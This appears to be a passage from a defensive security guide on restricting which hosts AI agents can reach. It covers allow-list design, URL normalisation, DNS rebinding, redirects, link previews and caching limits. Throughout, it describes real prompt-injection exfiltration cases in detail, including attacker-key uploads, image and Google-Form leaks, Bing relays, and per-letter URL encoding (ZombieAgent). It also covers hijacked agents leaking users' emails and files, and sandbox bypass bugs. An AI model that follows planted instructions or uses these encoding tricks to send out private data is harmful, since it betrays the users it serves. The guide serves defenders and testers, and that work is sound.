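Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot that day and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still valid to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' computers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the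 bot as the reported way in. Khan considers it the most obvious route, but couldn't confirm that the attacker had used it.

Limiting the bot to people who could already edit the project would have stopped a stranger from starting it, but the bot's purpose was to answer strangers. If a maintainer had to start the bot for each issue, an attacker would get fewer attempts, but the issue's title would still reach the model. Khan therefore recommends removing the bot's shell and file-writing tools and keeping shared caches out of jobs that hold publishing tokens. For any bot that has to accept public submissions, these restrictions matter more than who can start it.

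### Three lists for the team assistant

The table compares three ways to restrict the team's original assistant, which could both browse the web and read the project notes. It assumes that the five people and the single owner are all employees.

| | Everyone in the channel | Five employees | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor asks for the project notes | The assistant can post them | The assistant ignores the request | The assistant ignores the request |
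| A contractor asks for a summary of a hostile page | The attack starts | Nothing happens unless one of the five repeats the request | Nothing happens unless the owner repeats the request |
| A listed employee asks for the same summary | The attack starts | The attack starts | The attack starts |
| A listed employee quotes a contractor's message | The contractor's text reaches the model | It still does, under the default setting | It still does, under the default setting |
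| Cost | Outsiders share the assistant's full authority | Someone has to maintain the list | Everyone else depends on one person |

OpenClaw's current guidance accepts an open group if the operator trusts all its members. This channel doesn't meet that condition, because the client shouldn't be able to read everything in the team's notes. The list of five solves that problem with little downside if the team also keeps the assistant's answers about the notes out of the shared channel, where the client could read them without asking anything.

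Reducing the list from five people to one adds less protection than it seems to. The other four still need pages summarised, so they will send their links to the owner. If the owner passes these on without checking them, the assistant reads the same pages as before. A single owner makes more sense for an agent connected to that person's email and accounts, since nobody else should have authority over those.

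If the team has split its assistant, each half can have its own list of allowed users. The web assistant has no access to the notes, so the whole channel could use it for public research, as long as everyone understands that other members can see what they ask and that a hostile page could make it give false answers. The notes assistant can serve only the five employees, in a channel of their own.

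## Restricting which hosts the agent can reach

Even if only a few people can instruct the team's assistant, it will open a hostile page whenever one of them sends it there. An egress allow-list can still prevent the theft by blocking connections to every host the operator hasn't listed. A blocklist would be much weaker, because an attacker can cheaply register a new domain that isn't on it.

Allow-lists blocked every leak to an unlisted host in tests by Lan and colleagues and by Rahman and Kim. But an agent may have a fetch tool, a browser, a command shell and several add-ons, and an allow-list on one may not apply to the others.

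### Four places to enforce a list

| Place | What it can check | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | The full URL of each page the tool requests | The browser, shell commands and other tools |
| Browser | The URLs of pages and of the images, scripts and other files they load | Shell commands and other tools |
| Proxy | The host name, and the full URL if the proxy decrypts the traffic | Programs that can connect without the proxy |
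| Machine's firewall | The IP address and port of every connection | Unlisted sites that share an address with a listed one, and tools that run on other machines |

A host list in the browser has no effect on a shell command that downloads a page directly. agent-browser's documentation warns that its list is not an operating-system firewall and recommends adding network controls outside the browser.

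Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the opposite gap. Anthropic says its sandbox's host list applies to shell commands but not to the built-in WebFetch tool, which follows separate permission rules. The sandbox also doesn't cover tool servers, programs on the user's machine that give the agent extra tools. These run with the user's full access, so a hijacked agent could use one to contact a host that the shell can't reach.

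A proxy can cover many programs at once, but only if they have no other route to the internet. Programs usually get the proxy's address from environment variables, and some ignore them. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace with no connection of its own, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all. Most database clients therefore fail, even when their host is on the list of allowed hosts. The user can exempt such a command from the sandbox, but it can then contact any host.

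Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the host name the program gives it. Anthropic warns that a program might name a permitted host and then reach a different one, for example by domain fronting, which exploits how large hosting services handle requests for many sites. Preventing this requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

A firewall covers every program on the machine, but it usually works with IP addresses, which change and which many websites share. An operator can have the firewall block all outgoing connections except the proxy's and have the proxy check host names. Neither can control where a tool on another company's servers connects.

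### One request, step by step

Suppose the list contains `www.supplier.example` and the agent requests `https://WWW.Supplier.example/prices?item=12`. The software that enforces the list should do the following:

1. Parse the URL into its parts and take out the host name. A listed name that appears anywhere else in the URL doesn't count.
2. Normalise the host name by putting it in lower case, removing any final dot and converting accented or non-Latin letters to their standard ASCII form.
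3. Match the result against the list and refuse the request if no entry fits.
4. Resolve the name, which means asking the Domain Name System (DNS) for its IP address.
5. Refuse the request if the address belongs to the machine itself, an internal network or a cloud metadata service.
6. Connect to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.
7. If the server redirects the request to another URL, repeat all the steps for that URL before following it.

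Researchers found mistakes at most of these steps in 2025 and 2026. At the first step, Browser Use mishandled URLs with a user name in front of the host when it checked them against its list of allowed domains, according to *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Version 0.1.45 fixed this.

Claude Code's sandbox had a similar problem with normalisation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the sandbox's proxy could approve a hostname because it ended in a permitted domain, while the operating system ignored that ending and connected to another host. Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the fault, says it was present when the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says it found the fault itself and released the fix on 31 March 2026, before it received Guan's report.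 In both products, the list of permitted hosts was correct, but two pieces of software interpreted the same text differently.

### Exact names, wildcards and look-alikes

An exact entry should match one host, and a wildcard entry should match every subdomain of a domain. Products differ on whether a wildcard also matches the bare domain. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two kinds of wildcard for this reason, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives its rules.

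| Entry | Requested host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier.example` | `supplier.example` | Allowed |
| `supplier.example` | `shop.supplier.example` | Refused |
| `*.supplier.example` | `shop.supplier.example` | Allowed |
| `*.supplier.example` | `supplier.example` | Allowed by agent-browser, refused by Codex |
| `**.supplier.example` (Codex) | `supplier.example` | Allowed |
| Any of these | `supplier.example.attacker.example` | Should be refused |
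| Any of these | `fakesupplier.example` | Should be refused |

The last two hosts are look-alikes. Domain names get more general from left to right, so the owner of `attacker.example` can create the first one, even though its beginning resembles the supplier's name. A program that only checks whether the requested name starts with a listed one will let it through.

Claude Code made this mistake in the check that let WebFetch contact certain trusted sites without asking the user. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an attacker could have registered a matching domain and received requests without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed the check in version 1.0.111. A program that checks only the end of the name can make the reverse mistake and accept `fakesupplier.example`. To avoid both mistakes, the software has to compare whole labels, the parts of the name between the dots.

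The difference in how products treat the bare domain is mostly harmless in an allow-list. If an operator copies `*.supplier.example` from agent-browser to Codex, the agent can no longer open the supplier's home page, and someone will probably notice. In a list of forbidden hosts, the same misunderstanding leaves a site reachable that the operator meant to block. In OpenClaw's `blockedHostnames` list, the entry `*.example.com` doesn't block `example.com`, so operators need to add both.

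How much an operator can trust a wildcard depends on who can create subdomains under it. A company usually controls all the names under its own domain, but cloud providers let customers create names under theirs. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of `*.amazonaws.com`, which an operator might add so that the agent can reach one storage folder, but which also matches an attacker's folder. The operator should instead enter the full name of the host the agent needs.

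### What an empty list means

An empty list of allowed hosts could mean that the operator permits no hosts or hasn't set any restriction. The safe choice is to refuse every host, but software doesn't always do this.

- In Codex, turning on the network filter without adding any hosts blocks all external ones.
- agent-browser treats an empty list as an error and won't run until the operator either adds a host or removes the setting.
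- Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list and, in its ordinary interactive mode, asks the user about each new host.
- OpenClaw has separate lists for files and images that a program submits to it by URL. OpenClaw treats these as unset if they are empty, so operators who want to forbid such URLs have to turn the feature off.

The sandbox software in Claude Code had a bug: it treated an empty list of allowed hosts as no restriction. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. That seems too low for a team that had left the list empty to keep its agent offline, since the agent's commands could still reach the network. SecurityWeek dates the fix to 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available. Guan complains that affected teams had no warning, because Anthropic's advisory named only the sandbox software, which most Claude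 Code users wouldn't recognize.

### Internal and cloud-metadata addresses

Some addresses lead to the agent's own machine or the operator's private network. A hijacked agent could use them to read an internal site that has no password because its owners assumed outsiders couldn't reach it. Cloud servers also have a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which gives programs on the server information about it and sometimes temporary credentials. An agent that can open this address may be able to read those credentials even if the operator kept them out of the agent's files.

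OpenClaw's browser and its fetch tool both block these addresses by default. The block doesn't cover public servers, so it doesn't stop the agent from sending data to them, though an operator could easily think it does.

The software has to check the address as well as the name, because the owner of a domain can point it at any address. Codex refuses a name that resolves to a private address, even if the name is on the list. Claude Code lets a listed name resolve to an address on an ordinary private network, which is useful for a company's internal sites. It refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to the range that includes the metadata service. Claude Code skips this check if the operator lists an IP address directly or if the traffic goes through a company proxy that looks up the names itself.

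OpenClaw has had several faults in this area. Its fetch tool once missed some reserved address ranges. OSV describes this problem as low severity, with a fix planned for version 2026.2.22. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the browser also allowed access to private networks by default in some cases where operators would have expected it to block them. Version 2026.4.14 corrected this.

An attacker can also use DNS rebinding, which changes the address a domain resolves to between the check and the connection. The attacker's DNS server returns a public address when the software first looks up the domain, then an internal one when the browser looks it up again a moment later. GCVE's *GHSA-XQ94-R468-QWGJ* (2026) records that OpenClaw's browser was vulnerable to this before version 2026.4.10. OpenAI describes Codex's check as "best-effort" and says that full protection would require pinning the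 address for the connection, as in step 6 above. The attacker must control a domain that the agent may contact, so the risk is much lower when the agent can reach only a short list of well-run sites than when it can reach the whole web.

### Redirects and clicks

A listed site may redirect visitors to other sites. Many websites have links that count a click and then forward the visitor to whatever address the link contains. If the software checks only the first URL, an attacker can use such a link to send the agent, and any data in the final URL, to an unlisted server.

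The check has to come before each new request. OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance describes checking a URL before the browser opens it and, where possible, checking the final URL after the page loads. The second check may keep the agent from using a forbidden page, but by then the server has received the request and any data in it.

Two OpenClaw advisories from April 2026 describe requests that bypassed the browser's check for internal addresses. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33678 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) covers redirects to private addresses, and CIRCL's *GHSA-VR5G-MMX7-H897* (2026) covers pages opened by the agent's interactions with another page, such as clicks. Version 2026.4.8 fixed both. The second is easy to overlook because a command to click contains no URL to check.

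### Images, scripts, WebSockets and DNS lookups

Web pages make many requests of their own. Suppose a hijacked agent types a customer's name into a box on a page. A script on that page can put the name in the URL of an image on another server, and the browser sends the name when it tries to load the image. The agent hasn't opened another page, so a list that covers only page addresses wouldn't block the request.

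Scripts can also send data through a WebSocket (a connection that stays open for messages in both directions) or a beacon (a small message that a page sends in the background). agent-browser applies its list to all of these. It also turns off WebRTC, a browser feature used for video calls, because WebRTC traffic bypasses the part of the browser where agent-browser checks requests.

agent-browser controls WebSockets less tightly than images. It replaces the browser's function for opening a WebSocket with one that checks the list, but a script could in theory restore the original if the operator lets the agent run its own code in pages. The documentation recommends forbidding the agent from running such code and adding a firewall. agent-browser also does not let operators use a list with an existing browser profile or saved session, because pages in them might make requests before the checks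 are in place.

A DNS lookup can leak data even if the agent never connects to the host. To find the address of `blue-umbrella.attacker.example`, the operator's DNS service may have to query the server that the attacker runs for that domain. That query gives the attacker the text "blue-umbrella", which could just as easily be part of a password. Because the lookup happens before the connection, a firewall that only blocks the connection doesn't prevent the leak.

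The software should therefore check the name against the list before looking it up, as Claude Code's proxy does. The operator must also prevent programs from making their own lookups. Claude Code's sandbox does this by stopping sandboxed commands from sending ordinary DNS traffic out. Because so much software needs DNS, operators who build their own firewall rules may be tempted to leave it open to every program, and they should check that they haven't.

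### Current settings and their defaults

Most of these products need some configuration before they enforce a list, and some of the settings are easy to misread.

| Product | Default | What the list or filter covers |
|---|---|---|
| agent-browser | No restriction on hosts | Traffic from its own browser |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off | Shell commands and the programs they start |
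| Codex on the user's machine | Network off for commands | Commands and the programs they start |
| Codex in the cloud | Internet off while the agent works | The agent's cloud environment |
| OpenClaw's browser | Internal addresses blocked | Pages the browser opens |

Codex on the user's machine has one switch for network access and another for the filter. If the operator turns on only the first, commands can contact any host. Web search is separate from both. By default, it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the agent can look things up without its commands having web access.

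For Codex in the cloud, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points: an empty list of allowed sites, a list of about 70 sites that programmers commonly need, and no restriction. Operators can also limit the agent to requests that read information, which stops it from submitting most forms. They still need a list of allowed sites, because the URL of a read request can carry data out.

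Claude Code needs several settings for strict enforcement. By default, if the sandbox can't start, commands run without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after asking the user, but a rule that already permits the command also permits the retry without asking. To prevent this, the operator needs to turn on the sandbox, `failIfUnavailable` and `strictAllowlist`, and set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. The operator also needs to restrict WebFetch and any tool servers separately, or run all of Claude Code inside a container with its own network allowlist.

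Without `strictAllowlist`, people or models can add hosts during a task. A user who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" allows that host in future sessions for both WebFetch and shell commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model requests hosts for each command, and a second model decides whether to allow them. Codex can also send blocked requests to a reviewing model. Using a model to approve hosts reduces interruptions, but it makes the allowlist depend on a model's judgement again.

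According to PromptArmor, administrators of the Claude chat product can find a list of domains in the organisation's settings, under Capabilities and then Code Execution. GitHub limits which hosts its Copilot coding agent can reach by default and supplies a recommended list, and operators can adjust the restriction.

OpenClaw is harder to set up from its documentation alone. Its May guidance used one setting for wildcard patterns and another for exact exceptions, while the September version puts both in `allowedHostnames`, so an older configuration may need changes. OpenClaw presents these entries mainly as exceptions to the block on internal addresses, so an operator who wants to exclude the rest of the public web should test whether the browser refuses an ordinary site that isn't listed. Operators can also send OpenClaw's web and WebSocket traffic through a filtering proxy they run, as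 Hex (2026) describes in *OpenClaw Network Proxy Security Explained*.

### The cost of a short list

A list of permitted hosts works well for an agent that checks the same few sites every day, but not for one that has to find a new supplier or research an unfamiliar subject, because nobody can list the useful sites in advance. A list that permitted every site that might be useful would be so broad that it would provide little protection.

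Even a single known site may need several entries on the list of allowed hosts. Many pages load scripts, styles and fonts from other companies' servers, and agent-browser blocks these servers too unless the operator lists them. According to its documentation, pages will otherwise break, and its example for one web application includes three such hosts. A fetch tool that reads only a page's text doesn't need these files, so it can work with a shorter list than a browser.

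The list also needs maintenance, since sites move and tasks change. A record of refused requests helps, and OpenAI lets organisations export one from Codex. An unfamiliar host in that record might be a legitimate font server that was left off the list, or a sign that a page has hijacked the agent. Operators should find out which before adding the host to the list.

Operators should usually leave open research to a separate agent without private data.

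### A list for the team assistant

Suppose the team keeps its original assistant, which can read the project notes, and uses it to check prices at two regular suppliers and read the manual for one piece of software. The tracker key is now in a separate tool on another machine. If all of the assistant's own traffic goes through one proxy, the team could permit these hosts:

| Host | Why the assistant needs it |
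|---|---|
| `www.supplier-one.example` | Prices |
| `shop.supplier-two.example` | Prices |
| `docs.software.example` | The manual |
| `tracker-tool.internal.example` | The tool that looks up tasks |
| `api.chat.example` | Receiving requests and posting answers |
| `api.model.example` | Running the language model |

The list has no wildcards, and it needs no hosts for images or fonts if the suppliers' pages work in a text-only fetch tool. The tracker tool is on the team's private network, so the proxy needs an exception for its address and should keep blocking other private addresses. The tool should have its own list containing only the tracker. The machine's firewall should block every outgoing connection that doesn't come from the proxy, including DNS lookups, so that a shell command can't bypass the proxy.

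If an attacker now plants instructions on the first supplier's page, the assistant may still follow them and open the notes. But when it tries to send the notes to the attacker's server, the proxy refuses the request before looking up the server's name. If a contractor posts a link to a supplier that isn't on the list, the assistant can't open it, but an employee can read the page themselves or give the link to the team's separate web assistant. Adding each new host on request would be more convenient, but the contractor could then get an attacker's site onto the list just by asking about it.

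Before relying on the list, the team should test it with a server they control that isn't on the list. They should ask the assistant to contact that server through the fetch tool, the browser and the shell, and then through a redirect from a permitted site. They should also try a look-alike name and an internal address that isn't on the list. The assistant has to make these requests itself because a command that a person types may run outside the restrictions, as Anthropic notes for Claude Code. The team should then check the server's log and DNS records as well as the assistant's replies.

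## How data can still leave through permitted hosts

An allow-list restricts where the agent's requests go, but not who can read them after they arrive. Many hosts that operators most want to permit, such as code libraries and cloud storage, hold content for millions of customers. An attacker can open an account on such a host, often for free, and have a hijacked agent send the data to it.

### A permitted host and the attacker's key

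In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found a case of this on Anthropic's own servers. Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting was called "Package managers only". Despite its name, the setting allowed connections not only to hosts for downloading software but also to `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to send work to Claude. That host accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key is sent with it.

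Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains instructions and the attacker's own key. Claude saves the user's last conversation to a file and uploads it to the attacker's account. Each file can be up to 30 MB. Hiding the user's keys from the agent does not prevent this attack, because the attacker supplies a key.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork upload a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without asking for the user's approval. That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but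 the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic then put a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. InfoQ concludes that permitting a domain lets the agent use every function reachable through it.

### Questions to ask about a host

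PromptArmor suggests four questions for operators worried about data theft to ask when deciding whether to permit a domain. The table applies them to npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages), Google Docs, and a wildcard for virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Question | `registry.npmjs.org` | `docs.google.com` | `*.cloudapp.azure.com` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a customer get their own URL and monitor requests to it? | Only as download counts | Only what people submit to a form | Yes, by renting a machine |
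| Could the agent submit content with the attacker's key? | Yes, by publishing a package | Possibly, through Google's APIs | The attacker's machine needs no key |
| Could the agent submit content to a place the attacker controls? | Yes, a package | Yes, an online form | Yes, the rented machine |
| Does someone untrusted control the domain? | No | No | Microsoft controls the parent domain, but customers control the machines |

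npm, Google Docs and the Azure wildcard can all let data out, but the fixes differ. An agent that only needs to install packages can use npm through a proxy that permits downloads and refuses uploads. The same rule doesn't work for Google Docs, because its host also serves Google Forms. Google lets the owner of a form create links with the answers already filled in, and some of these links submit the answers as soon as a browser opens them. Opening one sends the same kind of request as reading a page, so a proxy that only refuses uploads lets it through. The Azure wildcard is the easiest to fix, because the operator can replace it with the full name of the one machine the agent needs.

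Code hosts such as GitHub are harder to restrict. A hijacked agent can copy data into a public repository, and an attacker can use a repository to give the agent further instructions. An operator can't remove GitHub from the list of permitted hosts if the agent's job is to work on code there, so the restriction has to apply to individual repositories, as it does in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends that operators approve a combination of host, path and owner. Checking the path alone isn't always enough. Browsers, for example, ignore the path in a website's list of permitted image sources after a redirect, so an image can come from a part of the host that the list was meant to exclude.

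Some services let a company block requests from accounts outside its organisation. The company's proxy adds a header naming the organisation to each request, and the service refuses requests from accounts outside that organisation. Anthropic offers this to enterprise customers and applies it to API keys as well as ordinary logins, which should block the attacker's key in Rehberger's attack. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* describes a similar header. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to add the header, so a proxy that reads only host names can't use this method.

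A host can change owners while it stays on the list. Salesforce's AI agent could display images from a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Willison reports that security researchers registered the domain and got the agent to send customer data to it in an image's URL. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent produces. An operator with an old list should look for expired domains before someone else registers them.

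### Chat apps that preview links

An agent can also leak data through a permitted chat service by getting the service to contact the attacker. Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts to show its title and an image. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that a hijacked chatbot can post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the URL, and the chat service then sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the link. Only an ordinary message to Slack passes through the operator's proxy. The request to the attacker comes from Slack's servers, so the operator's allow-list can't block it.

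Without link previews, someone would have to click the link for the data to leave. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings left previews on, so data could leave as soon as the agent replied.

Both services let the agent's software turn previews off. In OpenClaw, the operator sets `linkPreview` to `false` in the Telegram settings. A program that posts to Slack can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` for its messages. Users lose little without previews because they can still open the links. But clicking a link can also complete the theft, and Slack may still fetch a link if someone copies it into a new message. To prevent this, the software can remove links to unlisted hosts from the agent's replies before posting them.

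### Images that load by themselves

Images cause the same problem in an agent's own chat window. If the model's reply includes an image, the user's browser requests the image's URL automatically. Websites can limit these requests with a content security policy, which lists the hosts from which a page may load images and other material. Like an agent's allow-list, this policy can still let data leave through a permitted host.

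PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such a leak from an email program. The researchers sent a user a malicious email, and the user asked the assistant to summarise the past hour's messages. The assistant's reply contained an image whose URL was a link to the attacker's Google Form, pre-filled with text from the user's emails. Superhuman's policy permitted `docs.google.com`, so the browser requested the URL, which submitted the text to the form. One reply could carry the full text of several emails or parts of more than 40. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman turned off the affected features on Monday.

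SearchLeak, an attack on the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a policy that permitted only trusted hosts by using one of them as a relay. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how it worked:

1. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's search page that contains the attacker's prompt, and Copilot runs it.
2. Copilot searches the victim's email and writes a reply with an image whose URL contains the title of a message, which could include a security code.
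3. The browser requests the image while Copilot is still writing. Microsoft's software would have turned the image into harmless text, but only once the reply was complete.
4. The image's URL leads to Bing, which the policy permits. It uses Bing's search-by-image feature, which accepts the address of a picture to look up.
5. Bing's servers fetch that address, which is on the attacker's server, and the title arrives in the attacker's log.

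The attack needed all three weaknesses: the prompt link, the late clean-up and the relay. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by the time Varonis published the details in June 2026. According to trackr.live, an earlier attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, used a Microsoft Teams link-preview service as its relay. Operators should therefore check whether any permitted host fetches URLs for its users.

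They should also review logged requests to permitted hosts. A security team that skips logged requests to trusted sites to save time would miss the one to Bing, even though it contained the attacker's whole address and the stolen title in plain text. Logs detailed enough to reveal this will also contain the stolen data, so they need protection too.

Turning off images would have stopped SearchLeak at the browser's first request, if the rule applied while the reply was still arriving. But the assistant then couldn't display charts or product photos, and the rule would affect only what the chat window loads. Superhuman's assistant could open web pages itself, and PromptArmor used this ability to send emails to an attacker's server without any image.

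### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

Restrictions on images did not protect ChatGPT either when its agent opened URLs itself. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who had connected Deep Research to Gmail. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message, put them in a URL and opened it.

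Deep Research had refused simpler versions of the attack. It complied every time once the email told it to encode the details first and described this as a security measure. OpenAI limited which images ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no similar limit on the pages Deep Research could open. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own firewall could not have blocked it. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

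OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it had received them, with nothing added to the end. This prevents an agent from writing a secret into a URL, but not from choosing between URLs that already exist.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* took advantage of that choice. The attacker's email contained 37 ready-made URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To send a name, ChatGPT opened the URL for each letter in turn, and the attacker read the name from the order of the requests. Because requests can arrive out of order, *ZombieAgent* also used numbered copies of each URL, such as one for "a" in first place and another for "a" in second place.

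Rehberger had already described the idea in 2023, and Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, had used it to get past ChatGPT's check on the links it displays. That check always accepted `bing.com`, and Bing gives every page in its search results a fixed link that redirects to the page. Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter, then got ChatGPT to spell out private data with those pages' Bing links.

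Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Particle News, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly.

### Approving exact URLs instead of hosts

In January 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for using a public index instead of relying on a list of trusted sites. First, redirects can lead from a trusted site to an untrusted one, though software that checks each redirect before following it largely avoids this. Second, a strict list blocks so much of the web that users see constant warnings and learn to click through them. The second problem affects any assistant that people use for general browsing.

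OpenAI instead checks whether the exact URL is already in its independent crawler's index, regardless of who owns the host. If the agent tries to load a page or image whose URL isn't in the index, the software either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

A link to a Google Form pre-filled with someone's emails should fail this test even though Google owns the host, because the crawler has never seen that URL. Some harmless pages will fail too, such as one published a few minutes ago or one with a URL unique to the user.

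OpenAI promises protection only for data in the URL itself. The check doesn't cover private text that an agent types into a form on an approved page, and a user can ignore the warning.

Every product also needs the safeguard. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about it or use it. A few months later, PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* showed OpenAI's Codex displaying an image that submitted a user's emails to a Google Form, much as Superhuman's assistant had done. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

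Few operators can crawl the web to build their own index. But if an agent has a fixed job, an operator can list exact URLs by hand, such as the two pages where a supplier publishes its prices.

### How much a choice of URLs can reveal

Even with a perfect check on exact URLs, an attacker can learn something by seeing which approved page the agent opens. Rehberger says that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit.

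If the attacker can see which of *V* approved URLs the agent requests, each request reveals at most log₂(*V*) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 37 URLs, that is about 5.2 bits per request. A typical random API key might contain 128 bits, so the agent needs at least 25 requests (128 ÷ 5.2, rounded up) to send all of it.

| Approved URLs the attacker can watch | Most bits per request | Requests for a 128-bit key | Requests for a six-digit code |
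|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 | 20 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 10 | 2 |

These are the fewest requests that could work, and a real attack would probably need more. To need only 25, the agent must convert the key to base 37. If it sends the key in the usual hexadecimal form, it needs 32 requests, one per character. The model also has to make each request correctly, and longer attacks give it more chances to make a mistake.

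The check is still a great improvement over an open upload. Sending a 30 MB file through a choice of 37 URLs would take at least 46 million requests, whereas the attack on Claude needed one. Spelling out a 2,000-character page of project notes would take about 2,000 requests, and somebody might notice them. But small secrets remain easy to steal. The agent could send a six-digit login code by opening two pages on a site with 1,000 pages, and a single request could reveal whether a company has agreed to a merger.

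### Caching and limits on requests

Rehberger proposes making the attack harder by preventing the agent from fetching the same URL twice in a session. The software could refuse the second request, or save each page for a few minutes and give the agent the saved copy. In either case, the attacker's server would receive only the first request.

This stops an agent from spelling out a secret with one URL per letter. The agent can't send "umbrella", for example, because it would need the page for "l" twice. It also can't send a 32-character hexadecimal key, because hexadecimal has only 16 different characters, so some must repeat.

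The attacker can still get information from the order of the visits. There are 37! ways to order 37 pages, so if the agent opens every page once and the attacker can see the order, the visits reveal log₂(37!), or about 143, bits. That is more than enough for a 128-bit key, and choosing 29 of the 37 pages and visiting them in a particular order is just enough. Turning a key into an ordering takes a calculation that a model could easily get wrong unless it has a tool for running code.

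If the attacker can't see the order of requests, they learn only whether the agent opened each of the 37 pages, which is at most 37 bits. Rehberger notes that requests sometimes arrive out of order anyway, and software could shuffle them deliberately when an agent asks for several pages at once. Shuffling isn't possible when the agent has to read one page before choosing the next.

Even 37 bits is enough for a six-digit code, and an attacker can prepare more pages. With 128 pages, one for each bit of the key, the agent could open only the pages that stand for a 1. That would take about 64 visits on average, with no repeats and in any order. ZombieAgent's numbered copies would also work. A 32-character key would need 512 pages, one for each of 16 characters in each of 32 positions, and the agent would open 32 of them. All of these pages would have to be in the public index, but websites with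 a few hundred pages are common. Rehberger's proposal is worth adopting because it blocks the easiest version of the attack, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much can leak.

Limiting the number of requests caps how much data can leak in each session. If the agent can make ten requests, with repeats allowed, choosing each from 37 URLs reveals up to 52 bits in total, and choosing each from 1,000 reveals up to 100. Either is enough to leak a login code but not a full 128-bit key. The attacker may get the rest of the key in a later session, especially if the agent's memory preserves the injected instructions. A strict limit would hamper an agent that compares dozens of products. Limiting visits to each website is less restrictive, but an attacker can spread pages over several domains.

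The only way to stop browsing from leaking any data is to make no live requests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts browsing to pages OpenAI has already saved. OpenAI says no live browsing request leaves its network in this mode, so the attacker's server receives nothing. Tenable had seen ChatGPT reuse pages it had already opened, but in that case the first visit still reached the website.

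The setting has a serious drawback for anyone who needs current information, because search results may be old or missing. It also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, but it doesn't affect Codex's network access. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps can remain available, and data can leave through any app that can post or share it. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable such actions, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't be able to see the result.

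### The team's six hosts again

The team's allow-list has no code hosts, online forms or wildcards, but it includes the hosts for the assistant's language model and the team's chat service. Both serve many other customers. If the model provider accepts file uploads, a hijacked assistant could send the project notes to an attacker's account there, as Claude did. It might also be able to post them in another company's chat workspace with a key the attacker supplied.

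The team can't remove these hosts, but only the program that runs the model and passes messages back and forth needs them. The assistant's fetch tool and shell don't. The team should run that program under a separate account and have the proxy accept requests to the two hosts only from that account. If the software can't be divided like this, the proxy should decrypt those requests and refuse any that don't carry the team's own credentials.

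If a supplier's site publishes customer reviews, a hijacked assistant could also post the notes there as a review. The team can prevent this by permitting only read requests to the exact URLs of the price pages. If a site has two such pages, the choice between them reveals at most one bit per request, and only to someone who can see the site's logs. An outsider who planted instructions in a review normally can't see those logs.

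The team should also turn off link previews for the assistant's messages and test the new rules. It can open a second account with the model provider and ask the assistant to upload a harmless file using that account's key. To test the preview setting, it can have the assistant post a link to a server the team controls, then check that the server receives no request until someone clicks the link.

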